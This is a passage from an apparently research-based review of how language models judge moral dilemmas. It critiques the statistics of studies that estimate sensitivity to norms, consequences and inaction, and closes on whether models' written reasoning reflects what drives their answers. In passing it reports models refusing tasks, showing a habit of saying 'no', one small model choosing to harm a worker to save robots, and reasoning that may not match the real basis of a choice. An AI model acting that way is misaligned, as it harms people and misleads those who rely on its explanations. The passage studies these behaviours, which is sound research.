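| Model and condition | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, private | 0% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, observed | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama, private | 9% | 8% | 75% | 58% | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
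| Llama, observed | 8% | 8% | 67% | 58% | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1, private | 67% | 58% | 75% | 92% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1, observed | 75% | 58% | 92% | 83% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Wu and Deng conclude that norms, but not consequences, significantly influence all three models, and that Qwen and Llama tend towards inaction and DeepSeek-R1 towards action. Lu and colleagues' human participants had a C of 0.12, an N of 0.25 and an I of 0.45. Taken at face value, Qwen and Llama conform to norms much more than people do, while DeepSeek-R1 conforms slightly less and is much more likely to act.

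### How many answers did the study really collect?

Of the 24 acceptance rates in the table, 23 are multiples of one twelfth, as we would expect if a model gave the same answer to a story version all ten times. The one exception, Llama's 9 percent, is 11 acceptances out of 120, so a single run seems to have come out differently. The ten runs therefore add almost no information, and each condition contains about 48 separate pieces of information rather than 480.

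When the norm required the action, Qwen accepted it in five of 12 stories if it was beneficial and in seven if it was costly. This effect of consequences is negative, which the CNI model can't represent, so its estimate of C is zero. Liu and Liao's CAN formula gives −0.08. In its private answers, DeepSeek-R1 accepted beneficial actions in one more story than costly ones when the norm forbade acting, but in two fewer when the norm required it. C is again zero, and the CAN formula gives −0.04.

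Neither reversal is good evidence that a model prefers worse outcomes. Two coin tosses land the same way half the time, so a net difference of two stories could easily be chance. The numbers are also too small to show that the models ignore consequences. A language model with the human C of 0.12 would, on average, show a net change of only about three answers across the 24 pairs of versions that differ in consequences, which twelve stories can't reliably distinguish from no effect.

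The general conclusion also conflicts with one of Wu and Deng's estimates. They count C as significant when its 95 percent interval excludes zero, and DeepSeek-R1's C under observation is 0.11, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.18. By their criterion, consequences influenced that model, and about as much as they influenced Lu and colleagues' participants.

The evidence for norms is better. In private, Qwen accepted none of the 24 forbidden actions and 12 of the 24 required ones, while Llama accepted about two forbidden actions and 16 required ones. These differences are too large to attribute to quirks of a few stories. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 is less conclusive, with 15 forbidden actions and 20 required ones accepted. Even if exactly five answers changed, all in the same direction, chance would produce a result that one-sided about once in 16 tries.

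### Does the CNI model fit?

Wu and Deng describe how they compared parameters between conditions, but they do not report whether the statistical model fits the data. Studies of people usually report this.

The published acceptance rates are enough to calculate G², the measure of misfit. With 480 independent answers, G² in the private conditions is about 6.7 for Qwen, 5.0 for Llama and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1. All three values exceed the usual limit of 3.84 because consequences did not shift the answers by the same amount under both norms. If each story version counts only once, the values are a tenth as large (0.7, 0.5 and 1.4) and the CNI model fits easily. So if the runs are independent, the CNI model fails for all three language models in private, and if they aren't, Wu and Deng's intervals for the scores are much too narrow.

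Qwen's N of 0.50 illustrates the second problem. Wu and Deng give it a margin of error of about ±0.07, but with one answer per story version the margin would be roughly ±0.20. Their table also seems to swap two intervals in the Qwen rows. The N of 0.50 has an interval from 0.87 to 1.13, and the I of 1 has an interval from 0.43 to 0.57, so neither interval contains its own estimate. A later table, which covers pairs of agents, has the corresponding intervals in the right places. The swap looks like a typing error and doesn't affect the estimates, but a probability can't exceed 1, so an interval that reaches 1.13 is another sign that the usual calculation fails at the limits of 0 and 1.

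### Rules, inaction or a habit of saying "yes"?

Qwen's I of 1 indicates an absolute preference for inaction only if prohibitions and requirements are equally strong. A model that always obeyed prohibitions, was unaffected by requirements, and had no general preference between acting and not acting (an I of 0.5) would accept no forbidden actions and half of the required ones. Qwen's answers show the same pattern when averaged over the two kinds of consequence, so they are equally consistent with an extreme preference for inaction and with no preference.

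"Yes" means accepting the action in every version, so I also can't tell a preference for inaction from a habit of answering "no", or DeepSeek-R1's apparent preference for action from a habit of answering "yes". DeepSeek-R1 answered "yes" to 35 of the 48 questions in private. It accepted seven of the 12 actions that the norm forbade and that did more harm than good (58 percent). People in the first of the original CNI studies accepted such actions 29 percent of the time.

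In private, Llama gave the favoured answer in 20 of 24 congruent cases, Qwen in 17 and DeepSeek-R1 in 14. Random guessing would average 12. DeepSeek-R1's low N could come from careless reading, disagreement with the designers about the stories, or a loose standard of what counts as acceptable. The problem here is too little consistency, whereas Baron and Goodwin's clear dilemmas raised the worry that respondents may be too consistent for the CNI model to estimate I.

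Wu and Deng's certainty ratings don't help us choose between these readings. Qwen was less certain about forbidden actions when the consequences also opposed them (an average of 3.15) than when the consequences favoured them (3.97). We would expect the reverse from a respondent who felt the conflict between norms and consequences.

Several of the required actions involve reporting or stopping a colleague, so a model that had learned to reject violence and approve of reporting misconduct could also have a high N, even if its answers didn't depend on whether a norm required the action. Wu and Deng also kept the abduction story, which Gawronski and Ng recommend dropping. With 12 stories, one faulty story can change an acceptance rate by eight percentage points.

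### Observers and partners

Wu and Deng report that Qwen conforms less to norms when others can see its decision. Its N fell from 0.50 to 0.33, and an analysis of variance on its acceptance of required actions found a significant effect (p = 0.0147). The degrees of freedom show that the analysis counted every run as a separate respondent. By story, Qwen accepted 12 of the 24 required actions in private and eight when observed. Even if only four answers changed, chance would move all four in the same direction one time in eight.

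Wu and Deng also paired two copies of a model. In one condition, the copies decided separately and then learned each other's answers; in the other, they repeated the decision until they agreed. Wu and Deng conclude in the abstract that collaboration moderates DeepSeek-R1's tendency to act. This conclusion rests on acceptance rates, since they found no reliable change in any of DeepSeek-R1's three scores in their CNI comparison. For Qwen, they report significant drops in N, from 0.33 to 0.21, and in I, from 1 to 0.95. These drops correspond to two fewer required actions and one more forbidden action.

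This study gives reasonable evidence that Qwen and Llama answer differently when a story turns a prohibition into a requirement. The ranking of norms above consequences, the preferences for action and inaction, and the effects of company all need to be tested on more stories before anyone relies on them.

### Groups of models

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked whether language models judge dilemmas differently after discussing them. They tested GPT-4.1 and five open models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In one condition, a model working alone rated how acceptable a decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the other, two or three copies of the same model discussed the case for six rounds, and then each copy gave a private rating.

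When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, groups of models gave higher ratings than single models did, with about 1.8 times the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale. All six models shifted in this direction, Gemma 3 most strongly, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as from flipping a switch.

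People show a similar shift. Using the CNI model, Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) found in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* that human groups were more sensitive to consequences (C) than individuals were, but did not differ from them in sensitivity to norms (N) or general preference for inaction (I). So groups of people seem to accept the standard sacrifice more often because they give more weight to outcomes.

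Keshmirian and colleagues asked whether the same was true of language models. They used the CNI dilemmas, which they describe as a way to estimate C, N and I, but they report no such estimates in their July 2025 preprint. Instead, they compare the ratings of single models and groups separately for each of the four types of dilemma. The CNI model needs yes/no answers, so they couldn't have fitted it directly to these ratings.

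Across all six language models, the group ratings were significantly higher for only one type of dilemma, in which the action is both required and beneficial (p = 0.045). Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as a rise in C with no change in N or I, which would match the human result, but the CNI equations predict a different pattern for such a rise. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of acting changes when one parameter changes by 0.1, starting from the earlier example of a respondent with C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6.

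| Change | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C rises | +8 | −2 | +3 | −7 |
| N rises | −3 | −3 | +5 | +5 |
| I falls | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |

A rise in C mostly affects the incongruent cases. Whatever the starting values, it raises acceptance of forbidden and beneficial actions at least as much as it raises acceptance of required and beneficial ones. No change in a single parameter raises acceptance only in the required and beneficial cases. A strict follower of norms would also approve of an action that is both required and beneficial, so higher ratings in those cases are not evidence of utilitarianism.

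The missing changes could have been too small to detect, and ratings don't necessarily change in the same way as rates of acting. Given these possibilities, the data don't support any particular explanation, including the one Keshmirian and colleagues chose.

### Do the models differ in why they shift?

Keshmirian and colleagues also describe QwQ as a "utility maximizer", Llama 3.3 as an "outcome optimizer", and GPT-4.1 as breaking rules only when the gain is large. These descriptions are hard to reconcile with the reported numbers.

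The results are hard to interpret partly because the signs of the coefficients seem inconsistent. The coefficient for the pooled increase is positive, as is GPT-4.1's, at 0.427 for forbidden and beneficial actions (p = 0.049). QwQ's and Llama's are negative, at −0.363 and −0.868, although the paper describes both as shifts towards utilitarian judgement. Some comparisons may subtract the value for groups from the value for single models and others the reverse, but the paper doesn't specify the order.

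The description of Llama doesn't fit its label even if we ignore the sign. Its groups supposedly became more favourable to intervening when the norm forbids it, both where acting is beneficial and where it is costly. We would expect that pattern from a weaker N or a lower I. The paper then says that Llama's groups also became more accepting of the worst outcomes, but its example is the cases where action is both required and beneficial. By the paper's own definitions, acting has the better outcome in those cases. The prompt asks how acceptable a "decision" was, so some ratings may also refer to doing nothing.

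Similar problems affect the results on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that Keshmirian and colleagues used to separate equal concern for everyone's welfare from willingness to harm someone for a greater good. They write that groups expressed more equal concern overall, but their table of results for each model, labelled as comparing groups with single models, shows negative coefficients for equal concern in five of six models, three of them significant. Five of the six coefficients for willingness to harm are positive and significant. If that label is right, groups became less impartial and more willing to harm, and if the comparison runs the other way, both findings are reversed. In their discussion, they name Qwen3 as an example of a general willingness to violate norms, but it is the only model with no significant change on either attitude.

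The rise in ratings for direct harm does not depend on any of this and is the better-supported result, though its cause is an open question. In one discussion that the paper reprints, an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands over one of them. Two agents begin by rating the parent's choice at 2 and 3. They compliment each other's reasoning, gradually raise their ratings and finish at 6, after which one of them privately gives a 7. They talk at length about duress and "moral resilience", and seem to be seeking agreement at least as much as the better outcome. One conversation is weak evidence, and a general drift towards approval can't explain why ratings didn't change for dilemmas about indirect harm. But the possibility of such a drift is a reason for studies of groups to include cases in which acting is both forbidden and harmful,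 since higher ratings there can't reflect concern for the greater good.

### Scoring people who talk to models

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also used the two-condition procedure, but to score people after they had discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot. The researchers made two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one from outcomes.

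In the first experiment, with 124 people, the rule-based chatbot raised the average D from −0.23 to 0.60 on a standardised scale without reliably changing U. The outcome-based chatbot raised U from −0.24 to 0.60 and left D nearly the same. Two weeks later, without further conversation, the average D was still 0.37 in the first group and the average U was still 0.44 in the second. These large effects show that talking to a language model can change one score without much change in the other. The effects were less separate in the second experiment, with 274 people, where those who talked to the rule-based chatbot also had a much lower U than a control group.

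That experiment also illustrates how the confound between norms and inaction can affect a practical conclusion. Participants rated 11 new policies that a local government might adopt. The rule-based chatbot raised D, which reduced people's willingness to vote for each of the 11, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. It is hard to name a moral rule that forbids all of these. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people became keener to avoid moral violations and so preferred to leave existing policy alone. D can't show whether the chatbot taught people rules or made them more reluctant to change things, but the researchers could have checked by using dilemmas in which a norm requires action.

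They also had to exclude five people who gave utilitarian answers throughout, because D is undefined when U is 1. Excluding five people out of several hundred hardly matters, but a language model told to maximise outcomes might answer this way every time, and then D could not be calculated for it.

### What is known about newer models

Some recent studies of more capable models have changed the consequences in moral scenarios without also reversing the norm. Their results don't suggest that these models generally ignore outcomes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared how far people and language models changed their preferences when details were added to a scenario. It reports that when the details described severe harm, most models moved in the same direction as people, but larger closed models often moved much further. In a case about banning a controversial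 user from a social media platform to prevent harm, people shifted moderately, while some models completely reversed their preference.

This seems to contradict the near-zero C values that Wu and Deng found, though differences in the models or stories could explain the discrepancy. The larger shifts also may not indicate a high C, because models in the GPT-4 and Claude series reversed their preference just as completely when the added detail was that someone had suffered "sleepless nights and anxiety". A model that reacts this strongly to a minor emotional detail may be responding to whatever the prompt emphasises rather than to the balance of benefits and harms.

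Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent model in these comparisons, changed its answers less. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, it made the same decision in 84 of 100 dilemmas whether or not the prompt described the consequences. The 16 changes don't correspond to a C of 0.16, because the experiment added a description of the consequences instead of reversing them, and some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. They also can't show how Claude weighs outcomes against norms, because the norm stayed the same throughout.

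## What do other moral tests show about rules, outcomes and inaction in language models?

Most moral tests of language models don't vary norms and consequences separately, so they can't be used to estimate C, N or I. Some can still rule out explanations, because they change only one feature of a case or question. They also cover many more models than the CNI studies.

### Agreement with general statements

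The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Keshmirian and colleagues used on groups of models, has nine statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone's welfare), and four measure instrumental harm (willingness to harm someone for a greater good). *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave the scale to 15 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers ran each statement ten times under each of six instructions and averaged the answers. Some instructions reversed the scale so that a habit of choosing high numbers would cancel out.

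They conclude that most models endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, which matches neither the public nor any school of moral philosophy. The evidence that models reject instrumental harm is stronger. People in an earlier study averaged 3.31 on instrumental harm. Of the 11 models that answered these statements consistently enough to score, nine scored significantly lower than people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lowest at 1.53. On impartial beneficence, people averaged 3.65 and ten of 14 models scored significantly higher. But GPT-4 scored almost the same as people (3.64), and Claude 3 Opus (3.13) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.15) scored lower. These three were among the most capable models in the study, and they rejected instrumental harm but were not unusually impartial.

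The significance tests treat up to 300 answers as independent, although they come from only four or five statements. Marraffini and colleagues partly address this with 90 new statements, which GPT-4 wrote and three experts checked. The averages were similar, but the comparison covers only nine models and leaves out GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

A general habit of agreeing would raise both scores, so it can't explain why many models score high on one and low on the other. The reason models reject instrumental harm is less clear. One statement on the scale is that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more lives. A model may disagree for any of the reasons it might refuse to push the man off the footbridge. The scale has no matching statement in which the deaths achieve nothing, or in which a norm calls for the action, so it can't separate these reasons.

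### Single verdicts on dilemmas

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios that 1,675 Iranian speakers of Persian and English had answered in earlier studies. Both models gave deontological answers to some scenarios and utilitarian answers to others, so a few cases are weak grounds for calling a model "utilitarian". But the scenarios, which range from keeping money found in a wallet to torturing a kidnapper, differ in too many ways to show what made the answers change.

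Four of them happen to have the structure of a CNI story. A hospital director can take their son off a ventilator, which will kill him, to help five other patients. In one version this would save the patients' lives, and in another it would only spare them a painful lung inflammation. In the other two versions, the director can save the son by transferring him to a better hospital, but this may infect nurses with a virus, which could kill them in only one of the versions. A researcher could compare answers to the four versions in the same way as answers to the virus dilemma. However, one story is too few for reliable scores, and making the patient the director's son adds a parent's duty to the norm against killing.

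Newer tests often still rely on single verdicts. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday scenarios by Benedict Brady. Three language models vote on whether each response leans towards consequences or duty. In one scenario, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In cases like this, a model respects the norm by declining to act and breaks it by obeying the user. Claude models refuse tasks rather than lie. Grok carries out almost any request, so its responses may reflect obedience more than concern for outcomes.

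### Inaction and the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether models prefer inaction and whether they tend to answer "no". Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes their four studies. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did, even when acting would break no moral rule, so obedience to prohibitions can't fully explain the difference.

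404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of the other bias. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Language models tend to answer "no" both when asked whether they would leave the call to help and when asked whether they would stay on the call rather than help, which is contradictory. In the second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers were fairly stable. The third study found the same with everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

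This matters for the I parameter because "yes" normally means acting in all four types of CNI dilemma. Suppose a language model has a C of 0.2, an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.5, but 40 percent of its answers are an automatic "no" that has nothing to do with the story. The table shows how often it acts, and the scores a researcher would calculate.

| | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly | C | N | I |
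|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the habit | 40% | 20% | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With the habit, "yes" means acting | 24% | 12% | 48% | 36% | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| With the habit, average of both wordings | 44% | 32% | 68% | 56% | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The CNI model fits every row perfectly. With the usual wording, the habit of answering "no" looks like a strong preference for inaction. It also lowers C and N, because the automatic answers depend on neither consequences nor norms. If the researcher also asks each question in reverse, so that "yes" means doing nothing, and averages the answers to the two wordings, the I parameter returns to 0.5 but C and N remain too low.

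Comparing the two wordings also shows how strong the habit is. In every type of dilemma, this language model acts 40 percentage points more often when "no" means acting. The researcher can therefore divide the rates in the second row by 0.6 to recover the original rates and all three scores. The correction would be different if the habit affected only answers that consequences and norms had not already decided. C and N would then need no correction, and the usual wording would give an I of 0.7.

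Wu and Deng found high I values in Qwen and Llama. A habit of answering "no" is unlikely to fully explain these values if the two models resemble the ones that Cheung and colleagues tested, which also preferred inaction.

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Both biases appeared in the version its developers had fine-tuned as a chatbot, but not in the version without fine-tuning or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Training for chat may therefore cause both biases, though this evidence comes from a single model family.

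Replacing "yes" and "no" with labelled options doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral judgements changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings from such tasks don't hold up. Researchers therefore also need to vary the labels and the order of the options.

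### Stating the consequences

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* follows some of this advice. The researchers gave 22 models 302 scenarios, each with one option that breaks a common moral rule. They averaged the models' answers over three question formats and both orders of the options. They then added a sentence or clause about the benefits of breaking the rule. In one scenario, killing a gang leader is the only way to save some hostages. The longer version adds that his death could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.

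The result is the change in how often a model chooses to break the rule. A constant preference for inaction largely cancels out in this subtraction, as it does in the U score. The added benefits raised most models' rate of rule-breaking by 5 to 15 percentage points. The table gives the average increase for each rule.

| Rule | Scenarios | Increase in rule-breaking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
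| Do not disable | 38 | 13.9 |
| Do not deprive of pleasure | 24 | 13.4 |
| Do not break your promises | 12 | 12.7 |
| Do not break the law | 43 | 10.5 |
| Do not kill | 45 | 10.1 |
| Do not deprive of freedom | 25 | 9.6 |
| Do your duty | 19 | 7.9 |
| Do not cause pain | 10 | 6.4 |
| Do not deceive | 26 | 5.8 |
| Do not cheat | 27 | 0.4 |

The differences in results between rules probably reflect the benefits of breaking them rather than how strictly models apply each one. Killing the gang leader saves lives, while cheating rarely does, and it would be strange if models were more willing to kill than to cheat for the same benefit. If models almost never chose to cheat to begin with, a modest benefit might also be too small to change their answers. To compare the rules, researchers would need to offer the same benefit for breaking each of them.

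The added text also always favours breaking the rule, so the increase may partly reflect the prompt's emphasis rather than concern for outcomes. Adding equally prominent text about the benefits of keeping the rule would help to separate the two.

Still, the models don't seem unusually insensitive to outcomes. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, adding stated benefits raised rule-breaking by 8.3 points, well within the models' range. Vivid descriptions of suffering (10.5 points) and having a beneficiary close to the respondent (12.2 points) had larger effects on people, whereas stated benefits had the largest effect on most models.

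Models that rarely broke the rule in the original scenarios shifted their answers about as much as models that often broke it, which supports the basic idea of process dissociation. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 22 models, but it suggests that how often a model sacrifices one person for five is a poor guide to how much outcomes affect its answers.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* found that most decisions stayed the same when the researchers added consequences to the prompt. This may not show that the models were insensitive to outcomes, because the added consequences were bad for both options. A model whose decisions depend heavily on outcomes might give the same answer with or without them. In one dilemma, a teacher has seen a colleague and close friend bullying students. If the teacher stays silent, the bullying gets worse and the teacher loses the job. If the teacher reports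 it, the friendship ends.

The added consequences also didn't consistently bring models closer to human judgement. Three annotators voted on each dilemma after reading the consequences. When the consequences were added, Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the majority rose from 76 to 78 percent of dilemmas, while Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 78 to 67 percent. The two studies are compatible because one adds reasons for a single option and measures the net shift towards it, while the other adds reasons on both sides and counts changes in either direction.

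### Is low consequence sensitivity a failure to compare quantities?

*CORDA* offers some evidence on whether models with a low C give outcomes little weight or compare options badly. The researchers gave 90 dilemmas to ten models with 4 to 26 billion parameters, small by current standards, and told them to follow a stated order of moral priorities. When avoiding direct personal harm was the first priority, most models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 out of 1. When they were told only to minimise harm, first to humans, then to animals and then to robots, most scored between 0.72 and 0.93.

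The researchers take this gap as evidence that models handle prohibitions more reliably than comparisons of quantities, but they also warn that scores for different priority orders aren't comparable. Because they score each norm separately, a model can also do badly on one norm while following the instruction perfectly. If avoiding personal harm comes first, for example, a model that does so won't push the man off the footbridge. It then satisfies the prohibition but fails to minimise deaths, even though it has compared the numbers correctly.

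Four of the scenarios provide better evidence because they all offer a choice between one life and five. All ten models pulled the lever in the switch dilemma in over 90 percent of runs. In the footbridge dilemma, nine of the ten chose inaction in more than half of their runs, even when instructed to minimise harm. Compliance with that instruction fell sharply when saving the five meant throwing someone out of a lifeboat or taking a healthy patient's organs. An inability to compare the numbers can't explain the drop, because they are the same in all four scenarios. A general preference for inaction can't explain it either, because pulling the lever is also an action. The remaining explanations include a rule against direct harm and a trained tendency to avoid violent answers.

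In other cases, models did fail to apply the priorities. Command-R 7B was instructed to treat harm to humans as more important than harm to robots, but it chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots, on the grounds that the robots could help in future rescues.

A short calculation shows how much such errors could lower C. If a model considers outcomes in a share q of its answers and picks the worse option in a share e of those, then:

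C = q × (1 − 2e)

An error rate of 5 percent lowers C by a tenth, and a rate of 25 percent halves it. C reaches zero only at 50 percent, when the model is guessing. So comparison errors are unlikely to explain a C near zero in dilemmas that weigh one life against five. They could matter more in the CNI stories, where a model may have to judge whether paying a ransom will lead to more deaths than it prevents. Asking the model separately which option has the better outcome would give a rough estimate of the error rate e.

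### Do separate influences add up?

The CNI and CAN scores each describe the influence of consequences with a single number, regardless of the other details of a case. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the related assumption that a model's judgement of a person equals the sum of its judgements of that person's acts. They tested ten frontier models from mid-2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

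First, each model repeatedly chose the morally better of two people, each described by one act. The researchers used these choices to give 229 acts Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by wins and losses. The models then compared people described by two acts each, which produced ratings for 160 combinations. The models made 29,134 choices across both stages.

The sum of the two act ratings explained 73 percent of the variation in the combined ratings. This doesn't show that the models simply add, since almost any rule that counts both acts would predict the combined ratings well. A more direct test compared combinations with nearly the same sum. People with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong scored 35 points higher on average than people with two minor virtues, and the difference was positive in all ten models. That lead corresponds to winning about 55 percent of comparisons,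 so the departure from addition is modest. On five such comparisons, 25 human participants were divided, choosing the person the models rated higher 62 percent of the time.

These were judgements of people's past acts, so they don't show how a model combines a norm with consequences. But if models also give extra weight to extreme outcomes in dilemmas, a C estimated with five lives at stake may not apply when there are five thousand, or when the benefit is trivial.

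Even a model that simply adds the influences of outcomes and norms can violate the CNI model's assumptions. For example, such a model could start from zero, add 1 if acting is beneficial or subtract 1 if it is harmful, and add 1 if the norm requires acting or subtract 1 if the norm forbids it. A logistic function would then convert the total into the probability of acting.

| | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly |
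|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reluctance to act | 50% | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| Reluctance to act (1 less in every total) | 27% | 5% | 73% | 27% |

In the first row, consequences shift the answers by 38 percentage points under both norms, as the CNI model requires. In the second, they shift the answers by 22 points when the norm forbids acting and 46 when it requires acting, so the CNI model no longer fits. The CAN formula's C also falls slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34. The weight on consequences is the same in both rows, so a poor fit may come from how a language model turns competing influences into an answer, even if consequences matter equally under both norms.

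### Where the tests agree and conflict

The most consistent finding is that models avoid direct harm and usually keep to common moral rules. Nine of 11 models rejected instrumental harm more than people did, 19 of the 22 in the context-sensitivity study usually kept the rule in its original scenarios, and nine of ten were reluctant to push the man. Keeping the rule often also means doing nothing, so these results aren't three independent pieces of evidence for rule-following. Comparing the lever with the push is more informative, since both require action. Together with Cheung and colleagues' results, this comparison suggests that models have a special aversion to direct harm and a wider preference for inaction.

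The tests' results on outcomes conflict less than they seem to. Wu and Deng's near-zero estimates of C came from too few stories to rule out a modest effect, so they are compatible with the modest shifts in the context-sensitivity study.

The evidence on inaction is more mixed. Cheung and colleagues found a strong preference for inaction, but in Wu and Deng's study DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards action, and in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* the models often judged inaction to be immoral. The question format may explain part of this, because a model asked to rate how moral each option is can rate both acting and doing nothing as immoral, while a model asked to choose must pick one.

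The tests also treat refusals differently, which adds to the confusion. When a model refused, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* prompted it to choose one of the options. *CORDA* counted refusals as inaction, which matters for gpt-oss-20b, which refused 19 percent of prompts. The context-sensitivity study assigned a model a 50 percent rate of rule-breaking for any question format in which it gave no valid answer. The same refusal could therefore appear as a moral choice, a preference for inaction or complete indecision, depending on the test.

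## Can a model's reasoning or internal workings show that it follows a rule?

A high N, or a long run of refusals to push the man, shows that a model's answers are rule-conforming. To show that they are rule-following, a researcher needs evidence that the rule helped produce them and that the model would have answered differently without it. That evidence might come from the model's written reasoning or from its internal computations.

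The steps a model writes before it answers, called a chain of thought, can influence the answer because they become part of the text the model works from, whereas an explanation written after the answer cannot.

### Reasons before and after the answer

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) compared the reasons that models give before and after choosing. In each of its 640 trolley problems, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model decides which of two groups to save. The groups varied in size, age, gender, social status and fitness. Models either reasoned step by step before deciding or explained their decision afterwards. Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist (such as saving the most lives) and eight deontological (such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable).

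Samway and colleagues subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones. The average difference was 0.052 in reasoning before the answer and 0.230 in explanations after it, so about 53 percent of reasons were consequentialist before and 62 percent after. They conclude that reasoning before the answer favours deontological principles. This is true only relative to the later explanations, because the reasons given before the answer were almost evenly balanced on average. They were clearly deontological only in problems about gender (−0.143).

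When models reasoned before deciding, they gave fewer consequentialist reasons but saved the larger group more often. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. A late stage of training on preferred answers had a similar effect. It made the reasons more deontological in three of four models, but all four saved the larger group more often afterwards.

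One explanation is that some deontological reasons favour the larger group. If all lives count equally, five count for more than one, and models that appealed to equality more often saved the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues also suspect that a model that decides immediately relies on learned associations with age or status, then justifies the choice by its outcome. In either case, whether a model gives a consequentialist or a deontological explanation doesn't show whether outcomes or a rule decided its answer.

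The mismatch doesn't prove that any particular explanation was false, because the two sets of reasons come from separate runs, often with different choices. The deontological share also isn't a substitute for N, because the models chose whom to save, not whether to break a norm.

Reasons a model gives before its answer may still be more informative than explanations it gives afterwards. Across models, the earlier reasons better predicted how often a model saved the larger group. We would expect this if the reasoning influenced the choice, but as Samway and colleagues acknowledge, a correlation can't establish that it did.

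### The same kind of principle with different choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and classified more than 600 responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. At the lowest stage people try to avoid punishment, at the fourth they uphold social rules, and at the highest they appeal to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 percent of the models' responses, compared with about 20 percent for human adults.

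The stage of reasoning that models expressed barely changed between dilemmas, but their choices changed a great deal. Nearly all responses favoured breaking the rule in the trolley problem and in dilemmas about stolen food and a broken promise. Nearly all favoured keeping it when a doctor had to decide whether to tell the truth. Within individual models, moving from stage 5 to stage 6 had no consistent effect on the choice. The choice therefore seems to depend much more on the dilemma than on the stage of reasoning a model expresses.

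The paper also reports a strong overall association between stage and action (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). This figure combines results from different dilemmas, so it could arise if some dilemmas tend to elicit both a certain kind of language and a certain choice.

Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Their evidence doesn't establish this. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices, and someone can appeal to a universal principle either for or against stealing a drug to save a life. A respondent who reads the dilemmas carefully may also have good reasons for answering them differently. The results show that the stage is too general to reveal which rule, if any, determined an answer.

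Better reasoning wouldn't solve this problem. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55) on criteria that other experts had written.

### Does reasoning text drive the answer?

Reasoning text is called faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this with three conditions. The text must determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and changing it must change the answer. The last condition rules out text that agrees with the answer but plays no part in producing it.

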